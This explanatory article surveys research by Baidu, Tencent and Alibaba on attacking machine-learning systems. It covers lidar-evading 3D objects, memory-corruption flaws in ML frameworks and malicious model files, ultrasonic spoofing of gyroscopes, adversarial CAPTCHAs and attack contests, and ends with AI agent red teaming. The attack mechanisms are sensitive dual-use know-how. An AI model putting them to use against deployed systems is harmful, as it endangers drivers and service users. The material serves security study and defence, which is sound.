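Ma and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both mention lidar as a possible defence. A lidar sensor sends out laser pulses and times their return to measure the distance to surfaces around the car, which it records as a cloud of points. A printed pattern barely changes these distances, so a patch that works against the camera should not work against the lidar.

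Two employees of Baidu Research, which is separate from X-Lab, had already looked for a way to attack lidar in 2019, working with colleagues at the University of Michigan and the University of Illinois. *Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (Cao, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) describes their method, LiDAR-Adv. Their tests found a weakness in version 2.0 of Apollo, Baidu's own driving platform.

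Since colour was of no use, the team changed an object's shape. Apollo sorts the lidar points into a grid of vertical columns and calculates eight values for each, such as the number of points and the greatest height. A neural network uses these values to estimate where obstacles are, and other code then groups the columns into objects.

Counting points prevents the use of gradients. If a column contains five points and one of them moves slightly, the count stays at five until that point crosses into the next column, and then drops to four, so a small change in the shape seems to have no effect. Cao and colleagues replaced the count with an approximation in which a point belongs partly to several neighbouring cells. A point halfway between two cell centres counts as half a point in each. The count now changes gradually as the point moves, so the program can work back from the network's output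 to the surface of the object. The team then refined the approximation until it was close enough to Apollo's real count for the shapes to work on the original system.

They also simulated the laser beams, using directions from a real scan of a road. The program started with a cube and moved points on its surface to lower the network's confidence that there was an obstacle. A second term kept the surface smooth so that a 3D printer could produce the object.

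In simulation, objects 50 centimetres across escaped detection in 32 of 45 combinations of position and orientation. Objects 75 centimetres across escaped in only 23, because a larger object reflects more laser beams. The team also tried a black-box method, which needs no access to the network and instead changes the shape at random and keeps the best versions. It succeeded 28 times at 50 centimetres and 16 times at 75, fairly close to the white-box results. With a different goal, the program could make Apollo mistake an object for something else, such as a pedestrian.

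For the road test, Cao and colleagues designed one shape to escape detection from many positions and angles, printed it at full size and drove past it in a car with a lidar sensor. They ran the recorded data through Apollo, which detected the object in none of the 36 frames, compared with 12 of 18 for a plain box of the same size. The shape made detection worse, but Apollo also missed the box in a third of the frames, so it already had trouble with small objects on the road.

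Cao and colleagues examined each frame separately and did not consider tracking. That matters less here than it did for X-Lab's patch against YOLOv3, because an object that the detector misses in every frame never gets a track, so the attacker has no old track to erase. The test covered one stretch of road. The car also carried dashcams, but the team used their video only for reference, so the test does not show whether a camera-based detector would have found the object that the lidar missed.

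## Software flaws in machine-learning frameworks

Before Weilin Xu worked on X-Lab's printed patch, he helped write a paper about attacking machine-learning programs through ordinary bugs in their code. Developers usually build neural networks with a machine-learning framework such as TensorFlow, which does the arithmetic and reads the image and model files. An attacker who finds a flaw in the framework may be able to attack many programs that use it, whatever their models have learned.

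Xiao, Li and colleagues examined the Caffe, TensorFlow and Torch frameworks in *Security Risks in Deep Learning Implementations* (2017). Two of the four authors worked at Qihoo 360, a Chinese security company, and the other two at American universities.

### Why frameworks are exposed

A service that labels photographs has to open whatever its users upload, and many developers download models made by strangers. The code that reads these files must therefore handle deliberately malformed data. According to *IvySyn* (Christou, 2023), the core of machine-learning frameworks uses languages that leave memory safety to the programmer. These languages, mainly C and C++, are fast but allow errors like the one with the 16-byte name.

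The frameworks are also large. Xiao and colleagues counted more than 887,000 lines of code in TensorFlow, 590,000 in Torch and 127,000 in Caffe. Caffe relied on 137 outside libraries, and a developer using it for a small image classifier may never have heard of most of them.

The flaws the team found received 15 numbers in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. All 15 were in outside libraries rather than in the frameworks' own code, and 11 were in OpenCV, a widely used image-processing library. Those 11 could therefore also affect programs that used OpenCV without machine learning.

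### A crash, a remote shell and a wrong label

Twelve of the 15 entries list only a crash or another way of making a program unavailable. One of these flaws was in numpy, a mathematics library for Python. When its array-padding function received an empty array, a variable became negative and a loop never ended. Xiao and colleagues used a specially made sound file to trigger this loop and freeze a sample TensorFlow program that classifies city noises.

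Their most serious result came from a flaw in OpenCV's code for BMP images. These files can contain a palette, a list of the picture's colours. OpenCV reserved space for 256 colours of 4 bytes each, or 1,024 bytes, but copied as many colours as the file specified. If a file specified 1,000 colours, OpenCV would write 4,000 bytes and overwrite whatever came after the reserved space. The team used this flaw to make a sample image classifier in Caffe open a remote shell, which lets an attacker run commands on the computer.

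A memory error can also let an attacker change a classification without an adversarial example. Suppose a program stores a picture's scores in memory as 0.97 for "pistol" and 0.03 for "toy". An attacker who can write to that memory can swap the scores so that the program reports a toy. The network still works correctly, and the attacker does not need to know its weights. Xiao and colleagues also suggested taking control of which instructions the program runs, so that it skips the model.

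They did not demonstrate a wrong classification. One difficulty is that a program decodes an image before the network calculates its scores, so the real scores will overwrite any that an attacker writes too early. The attacker would have to change something the program uses later, such as the list of label names. Even so, the claim is plausible, because someone with a remote shell on the computer could make the program report any label.

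These attacks mostly threaten services that accept files. Keen's stickers could not have exploited a BMP flaw, because a car's camera delivers pixels directly. Xiao and colleagues agreed that a built-in camera lowers the risk, but warned that if the camera sends pictures to a server, an attacker could imitate it and attack the server.

### Blade Team's flaws in TensorFlow

In December 2017, a month after that paper, Blade Team reported a flaw in TensorFlow itself. The team found it while reviewing the public source code, according to Caixin Global's *Tencent Finds Vulnerabilities in Google's AI System* (2017). Tencent called the potential danger "huge" and claimed that ordinary hackers could exploit the flaw at low cost.

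TensorFlow's list of security advisories credits Blade Team with seven flaws, the oldest seven on the list:

| Part of TensorFlow | Flaw | Versions affected |
|---|---|---|
| Not specified | Out-of-bounds read | Up to 1.4 |
| GIF image decoder | Null pointer dereference | Up to 1.5 |
| BMP image decoder | Out-of-bounds read | Up to 1.6 |
| TOCO, the model converter of TensorFlow Lite | Error in reading a model file | Up to 1.7 |
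| Loading of checkpoints (saved model weights) | Out-of-bounds read | Up to 1.7 |
| Old version of Snappy, a compression library | Copying between overlapping areas of memory | Up to 1.7 |
| Configuration file | Invalid memory access | Up to 1.7 |

In an out-of-bounds read, a program reads memory outside the space that holds its data. In a null pointer dereference, the program tries to read data at an address where there is none, and usually crashes.

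The flaw Tencent announced was probably the out-of-bounds read in versions up to 1.4. If so, "huge" was an exaggeration, because such a flaw can reveal data or crash a program but does not by itself let an attacker take over the computer.

The BMP flaw began with an integer overflow, in which the result of a calculation is too large for the space reserved for it. In a simplified version, a decoder calculates the expected size of the pixel data by multiplying the width and height given in the file by the number of bytes per pixel. A picture of 32,768 by 32,768 pixels with 4 bytes each would need 4,294,967,296 bytes, one more than the largest number that fits into 32 bits, so a decoder that stores the result in 32 bits gets zero. It then accepts a file with hardly any pixels, tries to decode the full picture and reads far beyond the end of the file.

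This flaw might disclose the contents of the program's memory, according to MITRE's catalogue entry, *CVE-2018-21233*. On a shared service, those contents could include another customer's picture. But the attacker would see that picture only if the service returned the decoded image or something calculated from it.

The checkpoint flaw was similar, but the attacker had to supply part of a model instead of a picture. TensorFlow read the size of a data block from the checkpoint's "meta" file and added another number to it. According to ecosyste.ms' *Integer Overflow or Wraparound in Google TensorFlow*, a very large size made this sum overflow. The total could then look small, but later code still used the original size as a position in memory and read from the wrong place. The entry rates the flaw as critical, which is hard to reconcile with a description that mentions only reading memory.

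The error in TOCO was potentially more dangerous. OSV's *PYSEC-2019-208* (2019) describes it as a buffer overflow that could let an attacker run code locally. The attacker would first have to get a developer to convert a malicious model.

### Google's answer: a model is a program

Google fixed the BMP flaw in version 1.7.0 and the TOCO flaw in 1.7.1. It also told users why they should not trust an unknown model even if the framework had no flaws.

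By late 2019, TensorFlow's security policy stated that models are programs. A model can read and write files, send data over the network and start other programs with the permissions of the TensorFlow process. The policy therefore advised users to run untrusted models only in a sandbox, an environment closed off from the rest of the computer. Under the policy, a model that writes a file was not a flaw, because TensorFlow offers that function on purpose, but a matrix multiplication that lets an attacker run code was.

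An attacker who persuades a developer to load a malicious model may therefore not need to exploit a memory error. *My model is malware to you* (2025) describes such an attack, TensorAbuse, which uses TensorFlow's own functions to turn a model into malware. llama.cpp, a newer program for running language models, comes with the same advice to isolate untrusted models.

Google has since narrowed what it accepts as a vulnerability. Under the current TensorFlow policy, a memory error in one of the framework's operations counts only if an attacker can exploit it through a harmless, production-quality model. Google asks people who report such errors to demonstrate the attack on a model published by its parent company, Alphabet. It still considers BMP and GIF images from strangers safe to accept, so Blade Team's two image flaws would probably qualify today, but the checkpoint flaw probably would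 not.

Google's reasoning is sound in that a memory error gives little extra power to someone whose model can already run commands. But the policy leaves protection to developers, who may not set up a sandbox for every model they try. Google concedes in the policy that there is no good way to detect a malicious model, and *The New Frontier of Security* (Google, 2025) recommends saving models in safer file formats.

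### Baidu's automatic search for flaws

Baidu's researchers soon found far more flaws in TensorFlow than Blade Team had. Of the 200 TensorFlow advisories numbered for 2021, 86 credit people at Baidu, mostly in its X-Team, and 92 credit Qihoo 360. Two advisories credit both companies, so together they account for 176, or 88%.

InfoconDB's *AIModel-Mutator* (2021) reports that catalogued TensorFlow flaws rose fifteenfold from 2019 to 2021. *On Security Weaknesses and Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning Systems* (2024) cites the growth since 2021 as evidence that the risks are "expanding dramatically". But two companies found nearly nine-tenths of the flaws in one year, so the increase probably reflects how hard they searched more than any decline in code quality.

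Fuzzing is a common way to search for flaws. A tool sends a program huge numbers of altered inputs and checks for crashes. Many fuzzers keep the inputs that reach new parts of the code and alter them further. Xiao and colleagues had found that this helped little with the models themselves. Almost every image sent to a digit classifier passes through the same layers, so the fuzzer has no basis for choosing which images to alter further. It can easily miss a division by zero deep inside a layer.

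*AIModel-Mutator*, a 2021 Black Hat Europe talk by Feng, Chen and colleagues, proposed altering the model instead of its input. The contributors worked at Baidu Security and the University of California, Riverside, and included Kang Li, a co-author of the 2017 paper, and Zhong, who had presented the printed patch against YOLOv3.

When a tool changes random bytes in a saved model, TensorFlow usually rejects the file before running it. AIModel-Mutator therefore loads the model as a graph, a set of operations connected by the data that flows between them. It changes an operation or its data, checks that the parts still fit together, and runs the new model.

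The data consists of tensors, which are arrays of numbers that each have a shape. A tensor of shape 2 by 3 holds six numbers, and one of shape 2 by 0 holds none. The tool favours such empty tensors because programmers often forget to handle them. For example, an operation that divides by the length of a tensor's second dimension crashes the program when that length is zero.

The tool also looks for tensors that must be consistent with each other. TensorFlow stores a mostly empty array as three tensors, which hold the values present, their positions and the shape of the whole array. If each position has three coordinates but the shape has only two dimensions, code that assumes they match may read outside its memory.

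To write these rules, which improved a hacking method, Baidu's team had to know how machine-learning models represent data. Blade Team had needed little of this knowledge to find the image and checkpoint flaws, since similar mistakes can occur in any program that reads complicated files. Keen had used hacking to study a neural network.

Feng and colleagues found six new flaws in TensorFlow 2.4.3, and TensorFlow's developers confirmed them. The team also generated models that triggered 66 flaws already in the catalogue. These models show that an attacker could trigger the flaws on the computer of anyone who runs a malicious model file. A flaw matters less if someone can trigger it only by calling an internal function with strange values. Six new flaws is a modest number, though, and the slides include neither the running time nor a comparison with other tools.

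The method's value also depends on whether malicious models are a realistic danger, which the slides mark as an "open question". Feng and colleagues pointed out that small companies often download a model and adapt it, much as people install programs from an app store. Under Google's current rules, most flaws that only a malicious model can trigger would not count as vulnerabilities.

### Repairing code and repairing a model

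Baidu's X-Team found, among other flaws, a division by zero in TensorFlow's QuantizedConv2D function. Corgea's *Division by 0 in QuantizedConv2D* records that TensorFlow's developers fixed it with a single code change, which they included in version 2.5.0 and copied into four older versions still in use. Anyone can check this kind of fix by running the old attack again.

A patch protects only those who install it, and Tesla had not installed one for the old kernel flaw that Keen used in 2016. A patch may also leave similar mistakes in place. The null pointer flaw that Blade Team found in TensorFlow's GIF decoder affected versions up to 1.5, and TensorFlow's developers credit Baidu Security Lab with finding another in GIF decoding that affected versions up to 1.12. But developers can sometimes block a group of attacks with one check. After Xiao and colleagues' reports, OpenCV began to reject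 images whose stated width, height or number of pixels exceeded fixed limits.

Checking the file format can't stop an adversarial example, because the altered picture is a valid image. Developers usually have to retrain the model on such pictures with the correct labels, then test whether it still recognises ordinary ones. The attacker can then run the same search against the new model, which may have different weak points. Filtering the input is easier, but at settings suitable for normal driving, filters hardly helped against Sato and colleagues' dirty-road patch.

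Tesla quickly patched the flaws behind Keen's 2016 break-in but mentioned no plan to stop Keen's sticker attack. The difficulty of retraining may be only part of the reason, since Tesla did not consider the sticker attack a real danger.

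## Alibaba: sound attacks on sensors, adversarial CAPTCHAs and public contests

Some of Alibaba's security researchers also started with devices. In July 2017, at the same Black Hat conference where Keen explained its first Tesla break-in, Aimin Pan's team at Alibaba Security used sound to make phones, headsets and scooters respond to movements that had not happened. By 2021, a different group at Alibaba was running public contests in attacking image classifiers.

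### False rotation from a loudspeaker

A phone measures rotation with a gyroscope, a chip that contains a tiny mass on springs. The chip keeps this mass vibrating back and forth at a fixed frequency. When the phone turns, the mass also swings sideways, and faster turns make it swing further. *Sonic Gun to Smart Devices* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2017) describes this sideways movement as A cos(ω₀t), where ω₀ is the frequency of the chip's own vibration and A represents the rotation, positive for clockwise and negative for anticlockwise.

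To find A, the chip multiplies the signal by 2 cos(ω₀t) and filters out everything that changes quickly:

2A cos²(ω₀t) = A + A cos(2ω₀t) → A

The mass also swings strongly when sound of the right pitch reaches it, much as a wine glass rings at one particular note. This is called resonance. An attacker who plays such a tone can therefore make the mass swing sideways while the phone lies still. The chip performs the same calculation on this false movement and produces:

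output = Aᵤ cos[(ω₀ − ωᵤ)t − Δφ]

Aᵤ is the size of the swing, ωᵤ is the frequency of the sound, and Δφ depends on how the sound waves are timed relative to the chip's vibration. Alibaba Cloud's *Can Ultrasonic Waves Hijack Your VR, Drones, and Smart Devices?* gives the sound's frequency as roughly 27 kHz, too high for people to hear. Suppose the chip vibrates at 27,000 Hz and the attacker plays 26,999 Hz. The output then rises and falls once a second, so the phone appears to turn one way for half a second and then back. At exactly 27,000 Hz the output stays constant, so the phone appears to turn steadily. The attacker can reverse this false turn by shifting the timing of the sound.

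Researchers already knew that sound disturbs these chips. *Rocking Drones with Intentional Sound Noise on Gyroscopic Sensors*, a 2015 paper, reported that seven of 15 kinds of gyroscope resonated when tested with an ordinary speaker. One of the two drones attacked in the study lost control and crashed in all 20 trials. Another group had learned to control the output of accelerometers, which measure changes in speed. Pan's team claimed to be the first to use sound to control a gyroscope's output rather than only disrupt it.

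Tom's Guide's *Sonic Weapon Knocks Drones Right Out of the Sky* describes the results for each device:

| Device | What the sound did | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Oculus Rift headset | The picture rolled in a vertical loop | Headset lying on a table |
| HTC Vive and Microsoft HoloLens headsets | The picture shook | |
| iPhone 7 and Samsung Galaxy S7 | The picture in virtual-reality apps shook | |
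| Two self-balancing robots | They spun, backed up and fell over | One was a toy, the other home-made |
| Self-balancing scooter | It moved back and forth by itself | Only after the team cut a slit in its casing |
| DJI Phantom 3 drone | Its motors ran at different speeds | On the ground, without its rotors |

The last two results are weaker than the team's description of them. In the abstract for the talk, Wang and colleagues wrote that they had changed the drone's "flight state", which could lead to a crash, and that a scooter loses balance as soon as the sound hits it. But the drone was not flying, and the team had cut open the scooter, which an attacker usually can't do before someone rides it. According to Tom's Guide, the equipment worked from a few feet away at most. The team's slides list long-range attacks as future work, and a slide about real cars contains only a question mark.

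The equipment was cheap, however. The parts cost about $332 with one loudspeaker, but $320 of that was for a signal generator far more capable than the attack required. With the $16 generator the team also listed, the total falls to about $28. Range was therefore the main obstacle, and a more powerful loudspeaker might have extended it.

This attack resembles both hacking and adversarial examples. The software correctly processed the readings it received, and the team did not exploit a bug in its code. As with an adversarial example, the attacker gets a wrong output by choosing the input. But the error arises in the sensor rather than in a trained model, and a few lines of algebra fully explain it.

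An attack is easier to prevent when its cause is known. Wang and colleagues suggested casings that keep sound out, chips that do not resonate, checking readings against other sensors, and microphones that detect the tone so that the device can cancel it. The scooter's intact casing had already blocked the sound, although it was not designed to. A manufacturer can test each proposed defence against the original attack.

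### Adversarial CAPTCHAs

None of the commercial devices in these tests was an Alibaba product, but the group that worked on adversarial images faced problems much closer to the company's business. People write programs that open thousands of accounts on a marketplace to collect discounts or post fake reviews. Sellers of banned goods alter their photographs to get past the filters. A seller might also alter product photographs so that they appear in the wrong results when shoppers search with a picture.

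In all these cases, the attacker uploads a file. Unlike Keen and Baidu's X-Lab, the attacker doesn't have to account for how printers, distance or daylight change the image, so faint noise across all of it is a practical threat.

Websites use CAPTCHAs to stop automated accounts, but neural networks can solve many of them. According to Alibaba Cloud Developer, Turing Lab responded with adversarial CAPTCHAs, which contain perturbations that make them harder for programs to solve but leave them readable to people. Websites thus use the panda attack as a defence against neural networks.

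The website has one big advantage over an ordinary attacker, which is that its noise can be visible, because people expect a CAPTCHA to look odd and only need to be able to read it. But the website doesn't know which network the solving program uses, so it depends on transferability. The program can also blur the picture or convert it to black and white first, which may remove the noise. Its owner can also collect the new CAPTCHAs, label them by hand and retrain the network.

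Shi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial CAPTCHAs*, built a system to test these countermeasures. It combined 12 ways of generating the noise, eight of them new, with ten ways of processing the image and nine attacks that try to solve the CAPTCHA. They reported that the noise made CAPTCHAs significantly more secure and left them about as easy to use. Four of these researchers also worked on *Text Captcha Is Dead?* (2020), a study of a large-scale deployment. Yuefeng Chen and Yuan He co-wrote that study, and they are very probably the two Alibaba employees of those names who helped to organise the contests of 2021.

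Alibaba Cloud Developer claims that Turing Lab's method dramatically reduces automated solving but gives no rate. If a program reads each character correctly 95% of the time, it solves 0.95⁵, or 77%, of five-character CAPTCHAs. If noise lowers the accuracy per character to 60%, the program solves only 8%, but if it can keep trying, it will still get through after about 13 attempts on average. The noise is therefore most useful if the website also limits how often a visitor can try.

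The advantage may not last either. *A Survey of Adversarial CAPTCHAs on its History, Classification and Generation* (2023) cites a 2020 paper by Dongbin Na and colleagues that presents an efficient way to bypass adversarial CAPTCHAs. *Attacking Slide Puzzle CAPTCHAs Based on Time and Space Generative Adversarial Networks* (2026) deals with a different kind of puzzle, in which the visitor drags a piece into place, and cites Oedipus, a solver that uses a large language model for puzzles that require reasoning. Noise designed to confuse a network that reads letters may do little against these newer programs.

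### Contests with Tsinghua University

Alibaba also paid outsiders to attack models. Its AI Security Challengers Program was a series of contests on Tianchi, the company's platform for data-science competitions. In 2019, Alibaba and the AI conference IJCAI held a contest on attacking and defending image classifiers, and more than 1,000 teams registered.

For the sixth round, in early 2021, Alibaba Security and Tsinghua University organised two contests alongside a workshop at CVPR, a leading conference on computer vision. Three of the Tsinghua organisers had co-written *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) with Kurakin, Goodfellow and others. The paper reports on a similar contest run by Google Brain.

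The contests differed in what entrants knew about the models and how far they could alter the images. Tianchi's *CVPR-2021 AIC-VI* (2021) gives the terms for the less restricted contest. Teams of up to eight people could submit five times a day. The ten best teams shared $52,000, including $20,000 for the winner, and the 20 best got a fast track into Alibaba Security's graduate recruitment.

### The white-box contest

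Dong, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on ML Defense Models Competition*, explain that they wanted better ways to test defences. Many published defences had looked strong only because their developers tested them with weak attacks. All the models in this contest used adversarial training, which the organisers considered the most effective defence. During adversarial training, the developer searches for the most damaging change δ to each training picture, then adjusts the weights θ so that the model still gives the correct answer:

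minimise over θ: the average of max J(θ, x + δ, y), with every value of δ between −ε and ε

Entrants had the opposite goal. They submitted code that altered each picture within a fixed limit, and their score was the average percentage of pictures that the models misclassified. Some models classified pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes. For these, the code could change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, about four and a half times the change in the panda picture. Other models classified pictures from ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, where the limit was 4.

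The organisers first tested each attack on 15 known models, 13 of them for CIFAR-10. The best 100 teams then attacked 15 secret models, so an attack fitted too closely to the known ones would have failed. For the final, Dong and colleagues ran the 20 best teams' code on the same secret models with 10,000 pictures from each collection.

They also limited each attack to an average of 100 gradient calculations and 200 runs of the model per picture, so contestants had to decide how to use a fixed amount of computation.

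More than 1,600 teams took part. Most of the top six started from projected gradient descent, or PGD, which repeats the panda step many times and brings the picture back whenever it exceeds the limit. PGD can get stuck, so the teams restarted it from different points. A popular method for choosing these points, ODI, first changes the picture so that the model's output moves in a random direction.

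The third-placed team, S3L, noticed that on all the known models, an attack succeeded easily on about 50% of the pictures and almost never on another 40%, so the remaining 10% decided the contest. To identify the 40%, the team first attacked each picture with a larger change than the rules allowed, and skipped the picture if that failed. The team estimated from its statistics that this wrongly excluded only about one picture in 10,000.

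For 1,000 pictures, a budget of 100 gradients per picture gives a total of 100,000. If 500 easy pictures need ten each and the attack abandons 400 hopeless ones after five each, 93,000 gradients remain for the 100 difficult pictures. The attack can then use 930 gradients on each of these instead of 100.

The winners, a team called "green hand" from the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China, also skipped the hardest pictures. They restarted the attack 17 times, taking few steps at first and more in later restarts. Within each restart, they began with large steps and reduced them to a thousandth of the original size. They also replaced ODI's random directions with more promising ones. Their final score was 51.104, and the sixth-placed team scored 50.887.

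Such a small gap suggests that the leading teams had little room left to improve this kind of attack. The results of BorderLine, the fourth-placed team, also suggest this. On the known models, plain PGD scored 46.18, and adding ODI, a method other researchers had published the year before, raised the score to 51.76. All the team's other improvements together, including its own replacement for ODI, raised it only to 52.40.

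Adversarial training worked fairly well in the contest. Even the best attack left almost half of the pictures correctly classified, and its score included pictures that the models got wrong without any attack. But the result applies only to changes within the contest's limit, which a seller trying to get a photograph past a filter can exceed as long as customers can still recognise the product.

The contest also led to faster testing. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) describes one entrant's attack and compares it with AutoAttack, a standard test. Against one strong CIFAR-10 defence, AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 65.88% and the new attack reduced it to 65.78%. The new attack needed less than a tenth as many runs of the model and about a sixth as many gradient calculations. The extra 0.1 points make little difference to developers, but they can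 run the faster test far more often.

### Attacks judged by people

The other contest was closer to the problem a marketplace faces. Chen, Mao and colleagues (2021), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition*, argue that real attackers can make large, visible changes to an image if people still recognise the object. They set no limit on the changes and did not give entrants the target models, so entrants had to rely on transferability.

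Chen and colleagues chose 15,000 ImageNet pictures that the target models classified correctly and released 5,000 for each of the first two stages. In these stages, a computer scored each attack by multiplying three numbers between 0 and 1: its success rate, a measure of how natural the altered pictures looked as a group, and a measure of how similar each picture was to its original. The second stage lasted only seven days and used larger target models than the first.

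In the final, the organisers ran the teams' programs on the last 5,000 pictures and asked people to judge every successful attack. Five people voted on whether the picture still showed the same thing, and the attack scored nothing if the majority decided it didn't. Five people also rated the picture's quality on a five-level scale, and the attack earned up to one point depending on the average rating. The maximum score was therefore 5,000.

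About 100 teams made 3,007 submissions. The winner, AdvRandom, scored 2,210, or 44% of the maximum. Its members, from Peking University and the University of Waterloo, looked for the smallest change that would work on models they could not see. They divided the models they did have into two groups of eight. Their program designed a change against one group and tested it on the other, trying size limits of 4, 6, 8, 12, 16, 32 and 64 out of 255 in turn. It stopped as soon as the second group gave the correct label a probability below 1%. Easily attacked pictures therefore kept most of their quality, because only difficult ones received strong noise.

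A team could fool the models more often and still rank lower. Advers came fourth despite succeeding with 95.48% of the final pictures. AdvRandom's published quality score implies a success rate of about 78%, but people liked its pictures better. GoodAdv came second by hiding its changes in fine detail, to which human eyes are less sensitive. The contest also attracted a team from the Chinese military's Army Engineering University, which came fifth.

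Chen and colleagues had asked contestants for large, visible changes, which earlier researchers had made by recolouring objects or imitating motion blur. But four of the five best teams added limited noise, as in ordinary adversarial attacks. Advers tried several approaches and chose noise because it got a higher machine score. A scoring system that rewards similarity to the original favours small changes, even when the rules allow large ones. The contest is therefore weak evidence of what a seller could achieve by visibly editing a photograph.

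### An attack on models for unknown tasks

AdvRandom did not know the target models, but it knew that they sorted pictures into ImageNet's classes. An attacker on a marketplace may know neither the classes nor the training pictures, and too many test uploads could alert the company. In *Beyond ImageNet Attack*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied what such an attacker could do without sending any queries. Qilong Zhang, who had been on the team that won the white-box contest, worked on this as an intern at Alibaba.

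Zhang and colleagues trained a generator, a neural network that takes a picture and produces an altered version. They used 1.2 million ImageNet pictures and a public classifier such as VGG-16, whose weights they left unchanged. Once trained, the generator can alter any picture in a single pass, including pictures from tasks it was not trained on.

An ordinary attack is designed to change the classifier's final answer. Because that answer is one of ImageNet's own classes, the attack may not work on a model that distinguishes aircraft or birds. The middle layers of a network respond to features that are useful for many tasks, such as edges and textures. The generator therefore learned to make a middle layer's response to the altered picture as different as possible from its response to the original.

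It measured the difference by cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers. If a layer's output is (3, 4) for the original and (4, 3) for the altered picture, the similarity is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. If the second output is (−4, 3), the similarity is zero. Training lowered the similarity while keeping each colour value, on a scale of 0 to 255, within 10 of the original.

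The team also developed two variants. One randomly changed the brightness and contrast of pictures during training, because both vary between collections. The other averaged all the response maps in the middle layer to find the object, then concentrated the attack there. The average is more reliable than a single map, which may highlight the background instead.

The variant with random brightness and contrast worked best on four collections of small pictures with broad classes. These are the results with VGG-16 as the public classifier:

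| Collection | Accuracy without an attack | After CDA, the best earlier method overall | After the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes of objects and animals) | 93.78% | 66.41% | 52.81% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 74.27% | 32.37% | 20.82% |
| STL-10 (10 classes) | 77.59% | 72.91% | 67.55% |
| SVHN (digits from house numbers) | 96.03% | 92.17% | 88.03% |

The attack was far more effective on some tasks than on others. The model for house numbers still classified 88% of the digits correctly, perhaps because digits have little in common with the objects in ImageNet.

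The other variant worked better against models that distinguish kinds of birds, cars and aircraft, a task closer to sorting products. With the same public classifier, average accuracy over nine such models fell from 90.85% to 40.65%. The results again varied widely, with one aircraft model dropping from 92.23% to 15.36% while one car model still classified 61.52% of the pictures correctly. Developers often start such specialised models from a network already trained on ImageNet. If these models were built that way, they would share many middle-layer features with the model used to train the generator, and the attack would work less well against a company's model trained from scratch.

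The attack also needed only to produce a wrong label, which was the easier of the two goals that Liu and colleagues had compared. That may be enough for a seller of banned goods, who only needs the filter to mistake the product for something permitted. Image search is harder to exploit because the seller would want a particular wrong result. Zhang and colleagues tested public research models, whereas a commercial filter may also compress or resize uploads, which could weaken the noise.

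### EasyRobust and the cost of a defence

Alibaba AAIG publishes the code for this attack alongside EasyRobust, a library for research on robust computer vision. EasyRobust runs on PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework. A company can use the attack code to look for weaknesses and EasyRobust to try to reduce them.

Making a model robust can reduce its accuracy on ordinary pictures. The CIFAR-10 defence from the AutoAttack comparison classified 91.10% of them correctly, compared with 93.78% for the undefended model in Zhang and colleagues' tests. The two models have different designs, so adversarial training need not explain the whole gap. On a marketplace that checks a million photographs a day, a loss of 2.68 points would mean 26,800 more mistakes every day, even if nobody attacked the filter. Adversarial training also takes longer, because the developer has to attack every picture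 before the model learns from it. With ten attack steps per picture, it requires roughly eleven times the usual computation.

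## Zhuque Lab: from a list of AI threats to testing AI agents

Alibaba's contests dealt with one kind of attack, altered pictures sent to an image classifier. Tencent's Zhuque Lab, set up in 2019, helped draw up a list of attacks on every part of an AI system and later built a scanner that tests for some of them. According to the list, the lab worked on realistic attack exercises and AI security to protect Tencent's business and users, so it seems to have done general hacking as well in its early years.

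### A threat matrix borrowed from network security

Security teams often plan their defences with ATT&CK, a table of intrusion methods published by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. Each column is an intruder's goal, such as gathering information about the target, and each cell names one way of achieving it. A company can check whether it would notice each method.

Wu, Fan and colleagues applied this format to AI in *AISecMatrix*. Six of them worked at Zhuque Lab and six at Tencent AI Lab, a research group the company founded in 2016. The entries follow the life of a model, starting with the software and hardware it runs on, continuing through training, deployment and everyday use, and ending with damage such as wrong outputs or leaked data.

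Many of the entries are conventional hacking. One describes Microsoft's warning in June 2020 that intruders had installed mining programs on computers used for machine learning. The owners had opened a control panel to the internet for convenience. The intruders wanted the computing power, not the models. Another entry covers malicious model files. In the demonstration, loading such a file opened the computer's calculator, a harmless stand-in for malware.

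Other entries require knowledge of how models learn. In data poisoning, an attacker adds misleading examples to the training data. According to research that Wu and colleagues cite, changing 1% of the data can make a model misjudge a chosen picture in half of the attempts, even if the attacker doesn't know the model's weights.

A few attacks need both skills. One cited study reduced an image classifier's accuracy from 70% to 0.1% by changing 13 of the 93 million bits that stored the model. An attacker would have to work out which 13 bits to change and break into the computer to reach them.

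The matrix surveys other people's results. Tencent Tech's *What’s Inside Tencent’s AI Security Attack Matrix* reports that the team spent six months on it, collected thousands of papers and incidents, and marked each attack as well established, under research or a potential threat. These marks are useful because many of the attacks had worked only in research. Wu and colleagues wrote that several entries had no mature defence.

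### Whether Tencent was first

Tencent Zhuque Lab calls the matrix "the world's first systematic AI security threat framework". Its closest rival is the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) announced on 22 October. Microsoft and MITRE had developed it with 11 organisations, including IBM, Nvidia and Bosch.

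Tencent's text has no publication date, but it must be later than June 2020 because it mentions Microsoft's warning about the mining programs. The claim holds only if Tencent published the text before MITRE and Microsoft's announcement on 22 October, and even then it was less than five months ahead. Files from their project, *Adversarial ML Threat Matrix* (2020), date from 29 September, so MITRE and Microsoft had started before they announced it. Since Tencent's team needed six months, the two groups may well have worked at the same time.

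The contents of the two tables do not answer the question either. Both use the ATT&CK format and combine conventional intrusion with attacks on models. TechTalks' *The security threat of adversarial machine learning is real* (2020) gives reconnaissance and model evasion as examples of the rival table's columns, so the rival table follows the attacker's steps more closely than Tencent's does. It also came with a page of case studies. Tencent's table covers the stages of building a model in more detail, including attacks on the hardware and on a developer's computer. In one of these attacks, an intruder falsifies the training curves on the developer's screen, and the developer blames the design of the neural network.

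MITRE's table became *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue that MITRE was still updating in May 2026. The English text of AISecMatrix does not cover AI agents, which became Zhuque Lab's main subject.

### From a list to a scanner

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out tasks by using tools, for instance to read files, search a database or run commands. Zhuque Lab's scanner, AI-Infra-Guard, tests agents and the software around them. This is AI red teaming, which means testing an AI system by attacking it in its owner's interest.

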